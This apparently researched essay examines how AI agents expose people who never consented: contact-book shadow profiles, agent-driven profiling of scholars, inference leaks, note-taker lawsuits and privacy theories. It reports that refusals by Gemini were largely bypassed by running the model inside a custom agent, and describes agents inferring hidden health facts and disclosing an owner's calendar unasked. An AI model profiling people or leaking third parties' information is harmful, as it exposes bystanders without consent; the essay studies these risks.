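A shadow profile is a set of facts or guesses about someone who has never used a service, drawn from what its users have supplied. It usually starts with an address book. If Ruth uploads hers and Joan is in it, the service learns that Joan exists and that Ruth knows her. If Tom and Karim upload theirs and Joan is in both, the service has three of her links in the contact graph, the network of who knows or communicates with whom. It can then apply the reasoning above to those links.

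Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested whether a social network's data could be used to predict personal facts about people who hadn't joined. Researchers normally can't check such predictions, because the service has no true answers to compare them with. Garcia therefore used data from Friendster, a defunct social network, and treated people who joined later as outsiders at each earlier date. He tried to predict the outsiders' sexual orientation and relationship status from members' personal data and contact lists, then compared the predictions with what the outsiders later put in their own profiles.

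The members' data did predict facts about the outsiders. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and the two effects multiplied. This may be because an outsider appears in about k × g × d address books, where k is the number of acquaintances the outsider has, g is the share of them who are members, and d is the share of those members who upload their contacts. With 50 acquaintances, 40% membership and uploads by half the members, that comes to ten address books, as many as in Joan's example. Doubling either share doubles the number. The test is limited because everyone in it eventually joined. People who refuse to join anything may have unusual friends, or fewer friends who share their contacts.

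AI companies now collect address books too. According to the May 18 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), users may choose to connect their device's contacts. OpenAI then uploads information from the address book and checks which contacts also use its services. It will tell the user if any of the others sign up later. The September 10 version and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) of August 24 contain the same clause, word for word.

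OpenAI (2026) has also published a notice for people who do not use its services. In it, the company says it receives phone numbers from a user's address book but no names or email addresses. It hashes the numbers, stores the hashes with a link to the user who uploaded them, and keeps checking whether any match an account. It deletes the contact list itself after the matching step.

A hash is a scrambled code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same phone number always gives the same code, so codes can be matched, but the number can't be calculated directly from the code. However, there are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes a second. Anyone who knew the method could hash every possible number and look up the result. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this,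 but not the company that holds the key. OpenAI seems to handle the numbers unscrambled at first anyway, because a companion notice tells users that the company receives the numbers and hashes them afterwards.

Leaving out names protects against some harms, such as the theft of a readable address book, but it does less to hide who knows whom. If Ruth, Tom and Karim all upload contacts that include the same person, that person's code is linked to all three accounts, and the company could see that one unnamed person knows all three. OpenAI says it uses the data to match contacts and suggest connections, and nothing in its notices suggests that it profiles non-users. The Friendster example is about what a company could do with such data if its purposes changed.

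The later notification is a more immediate problem. Suppose a man still has the phone number of a former partner who has cut off contact with him. If he connected his contacts last year and she opens an account today, OpenAI may suggest her account to him. She did not upload anything, and she had no dealings with OpenAI when he uploaded her number.

OpenAI cites its own "legitimate interests" and those of its users, a legal basis that does not require Joan's consent. It also warns non-users that they may have limited ability to exercise their rights of access and deletion, because importing takes only seconds. The upload may be that quick, but OpenAI says in the same notice that it may keep the hashed numbers for future matching, so the speed of the import is a weak reason to limit rights over the stored record. People in Europe can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but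 Joan could do so only if she knew of the upload, and she would presumably have to give OpenAI her number so that it could find the hashed version.

Ruth's agent doesn't depend on this feature, since it can already open her contacts, names included.

### Putting scattered traces together

Many facts about a person are harmless on their own but, when collected, can support a conclusion that appears in none of them. This is called the mosaic effect. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could identify even a careful student. The student posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a security conference, with their name blacked out. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the platform labels the post with a city that has only one university. The conference then publishes its list of accepted papers with authors and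 affiliations, as conferences routinely do. Searching that list for first authors at that university reveals the student's name.

Detectives and journalists have always been able to learn about a person from other people's data, but this was rare because it took so much time, as tracing families through DNA does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent reduces the work. They randomly chose 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, all of whom consented, and gave their agent only each scholar's name and main affiliation.

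The agent works in a loop. It writes search queries, scores each result for relevance and novelty, and opens the promising pages. It extracts facts, images and links, and checks whether the page is about the right person. It adds each new fact to a file, replaces outdated facts and deletes those that new evidence refutes. At the end of each round, it looks for gaps in the file and for conclusions that follow from several facts together, and uses both to plan the next queries. The researchers ran the agent on several models, set human experts the same task, and checked every fact by hand.

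| Searcher | Facts per person | Share correct | Wrong facts per person, roughly | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 | 14 minutes |

The main reported result is accuracy above 90% within ten minutes for under $3. Of these runs, only the one with GPT-4o finished within ten minutes, and GPT-4o refused to profile nine of the 30 scholars. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took slightly longer than the human experts but found about six times as many facts. It also matched a photograph to the right person 83% of the time, compared with 40% for the experts.

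The agent's errors matter as much as the amount of information it found. Everything the experts found was true, though they found little. The agent compiled a much longer file on each scholar, but each file included several false statements that a reader would have no easy way to identify.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose scholars as a worst case, because universities and conferences publish so much about them that they are unusually easy to profile. The counts would probably be lower for a plumber. On the other hand, all three models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. The same method has also worked on people who do not use their names. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2026) describes four cooperating agents that read users' activity on pseudonymous platforms and extracted sensitive, identifying attributes.

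Refusals offered little protection. Google's Deep Research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused to profile any of the 30 scholars, but the same model refused to profile only one when the researchers used it inside their own agent.

Much of the material in such a file comes from other people. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point to universities, employers and community groups, which publish things like newsletters naming scholarship winners. They mean no harm and have little reason to take old pages down. The researchers also asked 60 people how invasive they found different kinds of profiling. Participants rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than those drawn from a single text, but they disagreed widely about whether looking into public information was invasive at all. These findings are compatible if people object to the combining of information.

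### Agents that combine facts without being asked

The profiling agent was told to find out everything it could, whereas Ruth only asked for a weekend by the sea. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies cases more like hers, in which the user has a harmless goal but the agent combines results from several tools into something sensitive. Its main example is an agent that infers an undisclosed pregnancy from innocuous details.

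They define a leak by comparing the conclusion with its ingredients. Let C be the set of facts the agent has collected and k the conclusion it draws from them. A leak occurs if

Sensitivity(k) − max Sensitivity(i) > δ,

where the maximum is over the single facts i in C, and δ is a threshold. In words, the conclusion has to be a good deal more sensitive than the most sensitive fact that went into it. This excludes an agent that merely repeats a secret it has read. Karim's loan request was already sensitive, so the inference that he is in debt might not qualify. A set of train times, pharmacy receipts and cancelled dinners might.

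The average leakage rate across eight models was 90%. It fell to 47% when the researchers added written privacy principles to the agent's instructions. They also found that advanced models often leaked because they reasoned well. This is expected, since a model has to connect separate facts before it can reveal what they imply together.

Qiao and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that the fragments would support a sensitive conclusion. The 90% figure shows that the models they tested usually combine such fragments when they are present. It doesn't estimate how often agents do this in daily use, where most errands probably don't involve fragments that would support a sensitive conclusion.

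Their second test is at least as relevant to Ines. Each scenario has a second version with one added fact that gives the evidence an innocent explanation. For example, a note that Ines drives her father to hospital would contradict nothing in her calendar, but it would remove the reason to think that she is the patient. A good agent should then drop that conclusion. The researchers combined performance on both versions into a single score. The eight models averaged 0.17, with none above 0.3, and the privacy principles raised the score to 0.62. So the models tended to draw the sensitive conclusion when the evidence supported it, but they did not reliably hold back when it didn't. An agent that cannot give up a bad conclusion is a problem whether or not drawing a conclusion is enough to wrong someone.

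An agent with memory can combine facts from unrelated tasks months apart, such as a cancelled dinner in March and a pharmacy receipt in May. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agent privacy, identifies inference from combined facts and inference across sessions as the two risks with the least protection. The survey also points out that information can leak outside the final answer. An agent's search queries, stored notes and messages to other agents can all contain it. Ruth's agent could keep Ines's treatment out of the group chat and still disclose it in a web search for seaside houses near an oncology ward.

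### Why people share too much about each other

Economists call the harm that Ruth's choice does to Ines an externality, which is an effect of a transaction on someone who is not a party to it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which a platform buys people's data and each person's data is also informative about others. Its main result is that the price of data ends up too low and people share too much of it.

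A version with two people shows how this happens. The platform wants to estimate one characteristic of Ruth and one of Ines. Each characteristic varies across the population with a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two women's characteristics is ρ. Each woman's data is a measurement of her own characteristic, with random error that also has a variance of 1. The model measures what the platform learns about a person by how much its average squared error falls. For Ines, the amounts are

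- ρ²/2 if only Ruth shares,
- 1/2 if only Ines shares,
- 2/(4 − ρ²) if both share.

Suppose Ruth and Ines are very alike, with ρ = 0.9. The platform then learns 0.41 about Ines from Ruth's data alone, most of the 0.50 it would learn from Ines's data alone. If Ines also shares her data, the platform learns 0.63, so her data adds only 0.22.

Now suppose that each unit of information is worth 1 to the platform, that Ruth doesn't mind what it knows about her, and that Ines loses 3 for every unit it learns about her. Ruth will sell her data for almost nothing. The platform gains 0.50 from what it learns about Ruth and 0.41 from what it learns about Ines, for a total of 0.91. Ines loses about 1.22. The sale leaves the three of them worse off by about 0.31 in total, but it still goes ahead because Ines, the only person it harms, isn't a party to it.

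Ruth's sale also changes what Ines would accept for her own data. Before the sale, she would have wanted at least 3 × 0.50 = 1.50. Afterwards she would accept 3 × 0.22, about 0.67, because so much of what she wanted to keep secret is already out. If enough other friends shared to remove 90% of the platform's original uncertainty about her, her price would drop to about 0.03, even though she dislikes being known as much as before. People who give away data for a small discount may therefore value their privacy highly but have correctly concluded that they have little left to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse, and that in some conditions people would be better off with no data market.

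In its basic form, the model assumes that the platform knows how people's characteristics are correlated and how much each person values privacy, that it makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and that people know exactly what their data would reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) casts doubt on the last assumption. In the study, 240 Americans judged what a language model could infer about a writer from short pieces of text, and they did only a little better than chance. If people can't foresee what their own words reveal, they are unlikely to do better with a shared calendar that concerns somebody else. Oversharing is therefore more likely than in the model, since even a considerate Ruth would not know when to hold back.

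The model also assumes that a person's own data adds less as others share more, which fits agents less well. Qiao and colleagues assume roughly the reverse for the cases they study, in which facts that are harmless separately become sensitive when an agent combines them. Each assumption can be true of different facts. A tenth friend's politics adds little once the other nine are known, whereas a clinic's name may reveal nothing until someone sees that the visits are three weeks apart. In the second kind of case, other people's disclosures make Ines's next one more harmful to her, and she has more reason to guard it if she knows what they have disclosed. The price of her data then no longer falls, though the externality remains.

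The model also ties harm to accuracy. Ines loses more as the platform's estimate of her improves, so a false belief about her counts as harmless. But a landlord who turned Karim down over a debt he had already paid would harm him as much as if he still owed the money.

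## What is owed to people who are seen, heard or written to while an agent is present?

An agent can infer a fact that nobody disclosed, such as Ines's chemotherapy. Capture is more direct, because the agent records what a person says, does or writes in its presence. The record may be accurate and involve no guesswork. The person is also on the call or in the chat, so somebody could ask for consent. Getting consent should be easier from a colleague in a meeting than from an unknown third cousin.

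People do sometimes ask. The difficulty is in working out what the other person has agreed to by saying yes.

### Presence and processing

In February 2026 Leonardo Borges, an engineer based in Australia, built an agent called Liv, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude. It has its own phone number, a profile picture and a sense of humour modelled on his. He added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal group chats with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes what happened over about two months.

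In one group chat, a friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt that the agent, Liv, did not react to it. Borges had asked her whether Liv could join, and she had agreed. But nobody had explained that Liv would process every message and picture in the group and could store what it took from them in files that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill conclude that she had consented to the agent's presence but not to its processing of what she posted.

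Consent to presence lets the agent take part in the conversation, while consent to processing covers what it does with the messages, such as keeping them, combining them with its owner's mail and calendar, or using them in another conversation. Borges and Gill think people confuse the two because they know AI from private chats, where any memory belongs to the person typing. In a group chat, the memory belongs to one member but includes information about the others. The mother's agreement was probably voluntary, but it was neither informed nor specific. To revoke it, she would have had to ask Borges to delete the files, because removing Liv from the chat would not have deleted them.

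The gap is wider in some products than in others. Borges and Gill note that when OpenAI brought ChatGPT into group chats, it chose not to use personal memory there or create new memories from the conversation. Someone who agrees to that agent's presence agrees to much less than Borges's friend unknowingly did.

Information also leaked from Borges to his friends. When one of them suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that the day looked open except for a family call at 11pm. Borges had not approved sharing this, and presumably neither had the relative on the call. The agent could also leak information between groups by storing a remark from one chat and repeating it in another with a different audience.

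The evidence is limited in places. Borges exported about 16,000 messages from seven conversations, some of them from before Liv joined, and twelve of the fifteen to twenty people in the chats filled in a questionnaire. All of them were his friends. He coded the material alone, and he now sells a version of the agent. The study doesn't include people who refused to have Liv in a group or quietly dropped out, who are the most likely to have objected. So it can't show how often people misunderstand what an agent keeps, but the baby photo clearly shows that they can.

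Borges ran into the same problem in his own research. His friends had consented to the questionnaire, but that consent did not clearly cover analysis of their messages. He went back to thirteen people to ask about the messages separately, and all of them agreed. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that asking again is practical, but they may have agreed partly because it is hard to refuse a friend who has already done the work.

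Asking also gets harder as more people use agents. If three of the five friends in Ruth's chat connected agents, each owner would need permission from the other four, or twelve permissions in total. These would cover three separate stores, each with its own settings, and most groups would probably not bother to ask.

### Does one person's agent defeat everyone's encryption?

Signal is a non-profit messaging app that uses end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can read it, not the company carrying it. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), argues that agents are undoing this protection.

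Whittaker's argument starts from the fact that a message has to be readable on the recipient's screen. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that Google and Apple have both released AI features over the past year that can read the contents of apps from the screen. Once the operating system has copied a message, Signal no longer controls whether the copy stays on the phone or goes to a remote server. Only one person in the conversation needs to have the feature switched on, which is why Whittaker says it "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation".

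In this scenario, people lose the assurance they wanted from encryption, that only those in the conversation would read what they wrote, even though the encryption is intact. A year earlier, Whittaker had said that an agent's access to messages "nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*). Meta responded in the same article that its AI features run only when users choose them and that its assistant cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. That is a real limit, but only one side of the conversation makes the choice.

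A person who sends a message may never find out that the recipient's AI agent has read it. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University, points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* that the sender's privacy settings don't help once the message has arrived. The recipient may not have chosen to give an agent access either. In July 2025 Google opened WhatsApp on Android phones to its Gemini assistant unless the owner changed the setting, and many owners learned of this only from an email.

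In November 2026 Signal began to block such screen reading by default on iPhones and, where it can detect an assistant, on Android. Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. Agents might still retrieve messages from a device's files, and Signal cannot yet offer the block on Mac computers. Anyone who wants to take screenshots can also turn the block off, which exposes their contacts' messages too, so Joan's protection still depends on Ruth's settings.

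The obvious reply is that Ruth could always have taken a screenshot. Martin Shelton makes this point in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*. He is writing about a plug-in OpenAI announced in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read, summarise, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app. Shelton grants that AI amplifies the risk, but he sees "a human trust problem" that has always existed, which is whether the person you are talking to will respect your privacy.

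Shelton is right that encryption never protected anyone from a disloyal friend. But a person who takes a screenshot copies one exchange, usually for a reason, and knows that she is doing it. An agent may read the whole chat history to book a table. A loyal friend who has connected an agent to her messages can therefore expose as much as a disloyal one. Choosing friends carefully gives less protection than it used to.

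The numbers also add up quickly in groups. Suppose one person in ten has an agent that reads all their messages. The chance that at least one other member's agent reads a given message is 10% in a conversation between two people, 34% in a group of five and 86% in a group of twenty. (This is the formula for cousins in a DNA database again, and it again assumes independence, which is doubtful for friends who recommend apps to each other.)

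Persistence is a smaller difference, because a screenshot can also outlive a message set to disappear. But an agent's copy may do so without anyone intending it, and a long archive has uses that a few screenshots do not. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of personal messages to build a program that imitates one of the researchers. The researcher's friends also did impressions in a guessing game, and acquaintances chose the program over them in 7 of 10 rounds, though ten rounds are too few to rule out luck. Such an archive also contains other people's messages, which someone could presumably use to imitate them.

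Whether the provider gains access depends on the product. OpenAI told reporters that message content stays on the user's computer and that the company doesn't save it to its servers. But OpenAI still processes the conversation when someone uses ChatGPT, and users can choose to save more. Shelton says Apple's system handles complex requests without letting Apple see them. If it works as described, it may reveal less to the company than a screenshot in an ordinary cloud photo album. Whittaker objects that such arrangements still let the companies decide how much privacy there is.

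The screenshot comparison is weakest on legal compulsion. A court cannot make a company hand over messages it does not hold, which is much of the practical value of end-to-end encryption. If an agent's provider stores transcripts or notes, police and litigants have a single place to ask for them. They could also seize a phone with screenshots on it, but they would first have to work out whose. A company's promises do not bind a judge. A Florida detective, for example, got a warrant to search all of GEDmatch, including the profiles of people who had opted out.

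Most people would tell their friends before letting a human secretary read their private messages. Ruth seems to owe Karim at least the same warning when the reader is software that keeps notes.

### Doorbells, glasses and cars

Home cameras can record passers-by who have not written to anyone or joined anything. In *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025) read the privacy policies of 20 video doorbell and security camera brands, chosen from about 100 partly for market share. All 20 policies met the researchers' criteria on the four points that mainly concern the owner: what the device collects, what control the owner has, how the company stores and shares data, and which laws it follows.

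Bystanders fared much worse. Eleven policies clearly acknowledged that a camera may record people who are not its users, five did so partly, and four did not mention it. The criterion for protecting bystanders required a practical way for them to learn of the recording and to object or seek redress. No policy fully met it, eight met it partly, and twelve did not meet it at all. Amazon owns both Ring and Blink, but of the two, only Ring's policy acknowledges bystanders.

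Even partial protection could be little more than an instruction to the owner. Google Nest's policy says "You (not Nest) are responsible" for obeying the law, which may mean putting up a notice or getting visitors' explicit consent. EZVIZ has its customers "warrant" that they have the approval of everyone whose information they submit. A customer whose camera overlooks a busy pavement can't honestly promise that every passer-by has approved.

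Liu and colleagues studied the wording of English-language policies, not how the devices behave, and a camera with a poor policy might still have a conspicuous recording light. But the cases they describe suggest that the problem goes beyond wording. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a British court found for a woman whose neighbour's Ring cameras had captured images and sound from her property. The microphones could pick up speech up to 20 metres away. In 2023 Ring settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, after the commission found that staff could watch customers' videos without consent. The neighbours and delivery workers in those videos had no accounts they could use to delete the footage.

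People can put a sign beside a doorbell camera, but camera glasses move with the wearer, so each new person needs a warning. Karim might see from the recording light on Ruth's glasses that the camera was on, but he would not learn from it that her agent could use his remark about money months later to set a budget.

Consent can't be the standard everywhere. A driverless taxi has to detect and track pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and no one would want it to ask first. But *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) explains that the company may also store some of the data and use it to train later vehicles. Los Angeles police have also published crime footage that they obtained from a Waymo car. Avoiding collisions justifies the sensing, but it doesn't by itself justify either later use. Since pedestrians can refuse only by staying off the street, the company owes them limits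 on what it keeps and why. Those limits could harm other pedestrians, because, as Sella-Villa acknowledges, removing details about people from the data makes the safety systems less effective.

### What can notice do when the user has to give it?

Telling people that an agent is present lets them change what they do. If Ruth says that her agent is listening, Karim can keep quiet about the debt collector or ask her to turn it off. This helps a good deal among friends, but it helps an employee less if her manager records every meeting, because she learns what will happen without gaining any say in it. A warning also doesn't reach people who are only talked about, and it comes too late for old messages. Karim wrote to Ruth about the loan two years before her agent read the message, so warning him now cannot change what he told her.

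Ruth can also explain only what she understands. Whittaker writes that Signal's developers have spent months on forensic investigations of how the new agents in phones read app data, because Apple and Google have documented so little of it. A user can hardly explain to her friends at dinner what takes professional engineers months to work out.

The user also has little incentive to give notice. She benefits from the agent, while telling people about it is awkward and might lead them to refuse. Some companies make it easier to say nothing. Granola, a meeting note-taker, takes sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears on the call. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises a complaint alleging that Granola advertises this invisibility as an advantage. Granola can give notice through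 a message in the meeting chat and a watermark on the video, but the user has to switch them on. Most customers of the DNA databases seem to have kept the default setting, and there is little reason to expect people in a hurry to start a meeting to change theirs.

A notice may tell people that they are being recorded but not who else will receive their words or for what purpose. A woman who called a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call would be recorded. She is now suing SoundHound, whose voice agent took the call, and says nothing told her that a separate AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes.

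### Recording laws and the note-taker lawsuits

Laws on recording conversations predate AI, and some require the user to get other people's consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains that one-party rules let a person record if any one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. All-party rules require everyone's consent. US federal law generally follows the one-party rule, while California requires all parties' consent to record a confidential conversation.

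The one-party rule resembles the screenshot reply, since under both a speaker takes the risk that the listener will keep a record. An all-party rule treats recording as a different kind of act from remembering. Where only the one-party rule applies, Ruth can let her agent record a call with Karim without his consent. In California, she would need his consent if the call was confidential.

Under an exception in federal law, one party's consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff suing Granola argues that the company's alleged breaches of California law are wrongs of this kind, so the consent of the customer who switched the software on does not count. If courts accept this argument, one customer's consent will protect note-taking companies much less than the federal rule suggests.

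Another dispute is over whether the company is an outsider to the conversation. California forbids outsiders to intercept communications in transit, and Otter.ai, which makes a popular note-taker, argued that it was only providing a service for the meeting's host. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed the case against it to continue. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs could argue that Otter was an eavesdropper because they had plausibly alleged that it kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing its models. A company that wrote up the minutes and kept nothing for itself would have a stronger defence. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that a year before the Otter ruling, another judge in the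 same district adopted the "capability" approach in a case about an assistant that takes pizza orders. Under that approach, a company can count as an outsider merely because it is able to use the conversation for itself.

| Defendant | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | It recorded and transcribed meetings without everyone's consent and used the recordings to train models | Main federal, California and Illinois claims continue; the judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some privacy claims |
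| Granola | It transcribed calls with no visible sign to the other participants | Pending since July |
| SoundHound | It transcribed a restaurant call and kept the data to improve its models | Pending in a California state court |
| Google | It gave Gemini access to private mail, chats and meetings by default | A judge dismissed the complaint in July because the plaintiffs had shown no concrete harm; they have filed a new version |

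None of these plaintiffs has won. The Otter ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). Several plaintiffs also failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy in the meetings they attended, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Lawyers at some companies have already begun to eject AI note-takers from meetings (PYMNTS, *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A*, 2026).

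The Google case shows how hard it would be for a third party to sue over an agent that reads mail. The plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The judge also refused to consider an order against Google because the plaintiffs could turn the features off. Someone who writes to a Gmail user can't turn them off, so that reason wouldn't apply to them, but they would find it even harder than the user to show what Gemini had read.

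Recording laws may not help Karim. California's ban on interception covers messages in transit, and his had been in Ruth's account for two years when her agent opened it. If he ever finds out, he can only complain to Ruth, unless data protection law gives him a claim.

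## Is it wrong to use a person's information without consent?

Karim may have no legal claim against anyone for what Ruth's agent did with his message, but someone may still have wronged him. People often betray confidences without breaking any law. Philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists disagree about when using someone's information wrongs that person, and their theories lead to different conclusions about the weekend by the sea.

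### A veto for everyone described

The simplest rule is that nobody may use information about an identifiable person without that person's consent. Under this rule, the agent could use what Tom posted, but it couldn't use what it found out about the other three until they agreed. The rule explains why Ruth's permission isn't enough to decide how Karim's message may be used. It also protects people equally, whether or not they have their own agent.

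Requiring consent is harder when a fact is about two people. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, imagine identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the news. Carl took a similar test years ago and told no one, because he felt the result was not only his to share. Carl is furious, since anyone who knows they are identical twins can now work out his result. A veto would let Carl keep his secret only by stopping Peter from talking about his own heart.

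Few people could describe their childhood without describing their parents. In *Whose story is it?*, a study of mental health patients and their carers, carers and some of the patients thought that a carer should be able to take part in research independently of the patient, though they also saw value in the two talking about it. A patient with a veto could stop a carer from describing years of the carer's own life.

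Munch and Mainz divide the right to privacy into a claim to keep others away from one's personal information and a power to waive that claim, as when someone invites a friend to read their diary. They argue that people don't violate others' claims by sharing facts about themselves that let a listener infer something about those others. Their argument relies on the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's condition that a duty must depend on facts that the person who has the duty could in principle find out. But what a listener can infer depends on what the listener already knows. In one of their examples, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly and carefully leaves out anything medical. The friend happens to have been reading medical journals and works out a good deal about the brother's health. If Miles has wronged his brother, he did so through a mistake he could not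 reasonably have avoided. If he had kept quiet to be safe, he might have gone without a friend's advice unnecessarily.

Their second argument is about fairness. Suppose people had to answer for whatever others infer about third parties from what they disclose. They might then also count as having permitted whatever others infer about themselves. In that case, a man who sends a holiday photograph has permitted the viewer to conclude from his missing wedding ring that his marriage is in trouble, though he never meant to. If he hasn't permitted this, he is protected from unforeseen inferences from his own photographs, while everyone else has to answer for unforeseen inferences about him from theirs. Munch and Mainz reject both results. They allow that genetic information may be an exception, because it is common knowledge that relatives share DNA.

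These arguments show that other people should not have a veto over what someone says about their own life. They give much weaker support to what Ruth's agent did, because it was not talking about Ruth's own life when it asked the owner of the house about instalments. Munch and Mainz regard sharing private information about someone else as a standard violation of privacy. The excuse of ignorance they offer also fits Ruth better than the company behind her agent. They accept that the owner of an anonymised database should guard against re-identification, because professionals know the risk and can reduce it. A company can likewise test what its agent infers from calendars and messages, as Qiao and colleagues did with eight models.

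Still, giving everyone a veto over the use of their information would be as unworkable for mailboxes as for DNA databases, because the agent would have to read the mail to find out whose permission it needed.

### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that each setting in which people share information has its own norms, and that people should gather information and pass it on only in ways that suit the setting and obey those norms. If a patient tells her doctor how much she drinks, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling her employer would break the norms of medical care.

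Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as in confidence, for payment or by court order. Changing any one of the five can make a proper flow improper. Karim's message created three flows.

| Parameter | Karim asks Ruth for a loan | The agent reads the message to set a budget | The agent asks about instalments |
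|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Karim | Ruth, through her mailbox | Ruth's agent |
| Recipient | Ruth | The agent and the company that runs it | The owner of the house |
| Subject | Karim and perhaps his brother | The same | Karim, as "one guest" |
| Type of information | A debt and a request for money | The same, plus the conclusion that he is still in debt | A guest's difficulty in paying at once |
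| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that a friend can decide whether to help | Ruth gave access to all her mail | The owner must know in order to agree terms |

Karim's request fits the norms of friendship, under which people tell each other intimate things and expect them to go no further. The question to the owner breaks those norms, though leaving out Karim's name makes it less serious. The agent's reading is harder to judge. The recipient and the transmission principle have both changed, but there is hardly a settled norm for software that reads a friend's letters to book a house. Few people mind that spam filters have scanned everybody's mail for decades, but most would mind if Ruth hired a stranger to read their letters. Whether the agent's reading breaks a norm depends on whether the agent is more like the filter or the stranger.

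Critics therefore object that the theory favours existing norms and offers little guidance where there are none. Existing norms can also be bad, as in families that see nothing wrong with a husband opening his wife's letters. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, deals with a further gap. Bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning, so the theory's norms don't cover them. The three-week interval in Ines's calendar is similar, since no norm of friendship covers intervals.

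Nissenbaum can reply that the norms are only a starting point, having called systems of social rules "the crucial starting place" for understanding commitments to privacy in an earlier essay (Nissenbaum, 2007). The theory allows a new practice to replace an old norm if it better serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting. People confide in friends to get help without exposing themselves further. An agent that quietly lowers a price ceiling may serve that purpose, but a note on Karim's finances in a company's files seems unlikely to.

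This is a good reply, but it means that in new cases the answer depends on the purposes of friendship, and the five parameters only describe the case. Ruth and Karim may disagree about those purposes. The theory still has very few opponents. *The danger of contextual integrity* describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. A review of computer scientists who discuss it found "various levels of comprehension, but no dissenters". Computer scientists may like the theory partly because five parameters are easy to put into a program.

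### The joint account

Doctors face a version of the twins' problem when a patient's genetic test reveals a risk to relatives. The usual rule in Britain is that the result is confidential to the patient, and doctors disclose it without consent only in rare cases. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* describes an alternative proposed by Michael Parker and Anneke Lucassen. They argue that genetic information, apart from new mutations, is "essentially and unavoidably familial in nature", and that doctors should treat it as if the family held it in a joint account. Doctors would then routinely share it with relatives unless doing so put the patient at risk of serious harm. For example, a woman who learns that she carries a mutation for breast cancer has also learned something about her sisters, and under this model her refusal alone wouldn't stop doctors from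 telling them.

The geneticist Angus Clarke opposed Lucassen in a debate in the BMJ, a medical journal. According to BioEdge's *DEBATE*, he considers genetic information private and personal. Doctors have a duty to report infectious diseases, but he thinks a genetic defect doesn't threaten the same immediate and grave damage. Some patients might also avoid testing if they expected the clinic to inform their families.

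Supporters of the model can answer that relatives need to know only that a mutation runs in the family, not who has cancer. *Using a genetic test result in the care of family members* argues that in many cases confidentiality should not stop doctors from using familial information to treat relatives. The conflict may also be less common than the debate suggests. According to *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine*, patients reportedly seldom refuse outright to tell their relatives. More often they put it off, or say they will and then don't. A new default would mainly help when patients delay, and acting in those cases is easier to defend than overriding a refusal. The two opponents later wrote an article together about where they agree, *In the family* (Lucassen and Clarke, 2021).

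The model fits some of the information about the trip. The date and the price of the house concern all five friends, so each of them has as good a claim to those facts as Ruth does. Karim's debt is different because it isn't information about Ruth. At most, she and Karim hold their correspondence jointly, and under the model neither of them has a right to give a company access to it. Ruth might not expect that Karim may also ask to see any notes the agent keeps on the correspondence, if those notes are part of the joint account.

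### What could Karim reasonably reject?

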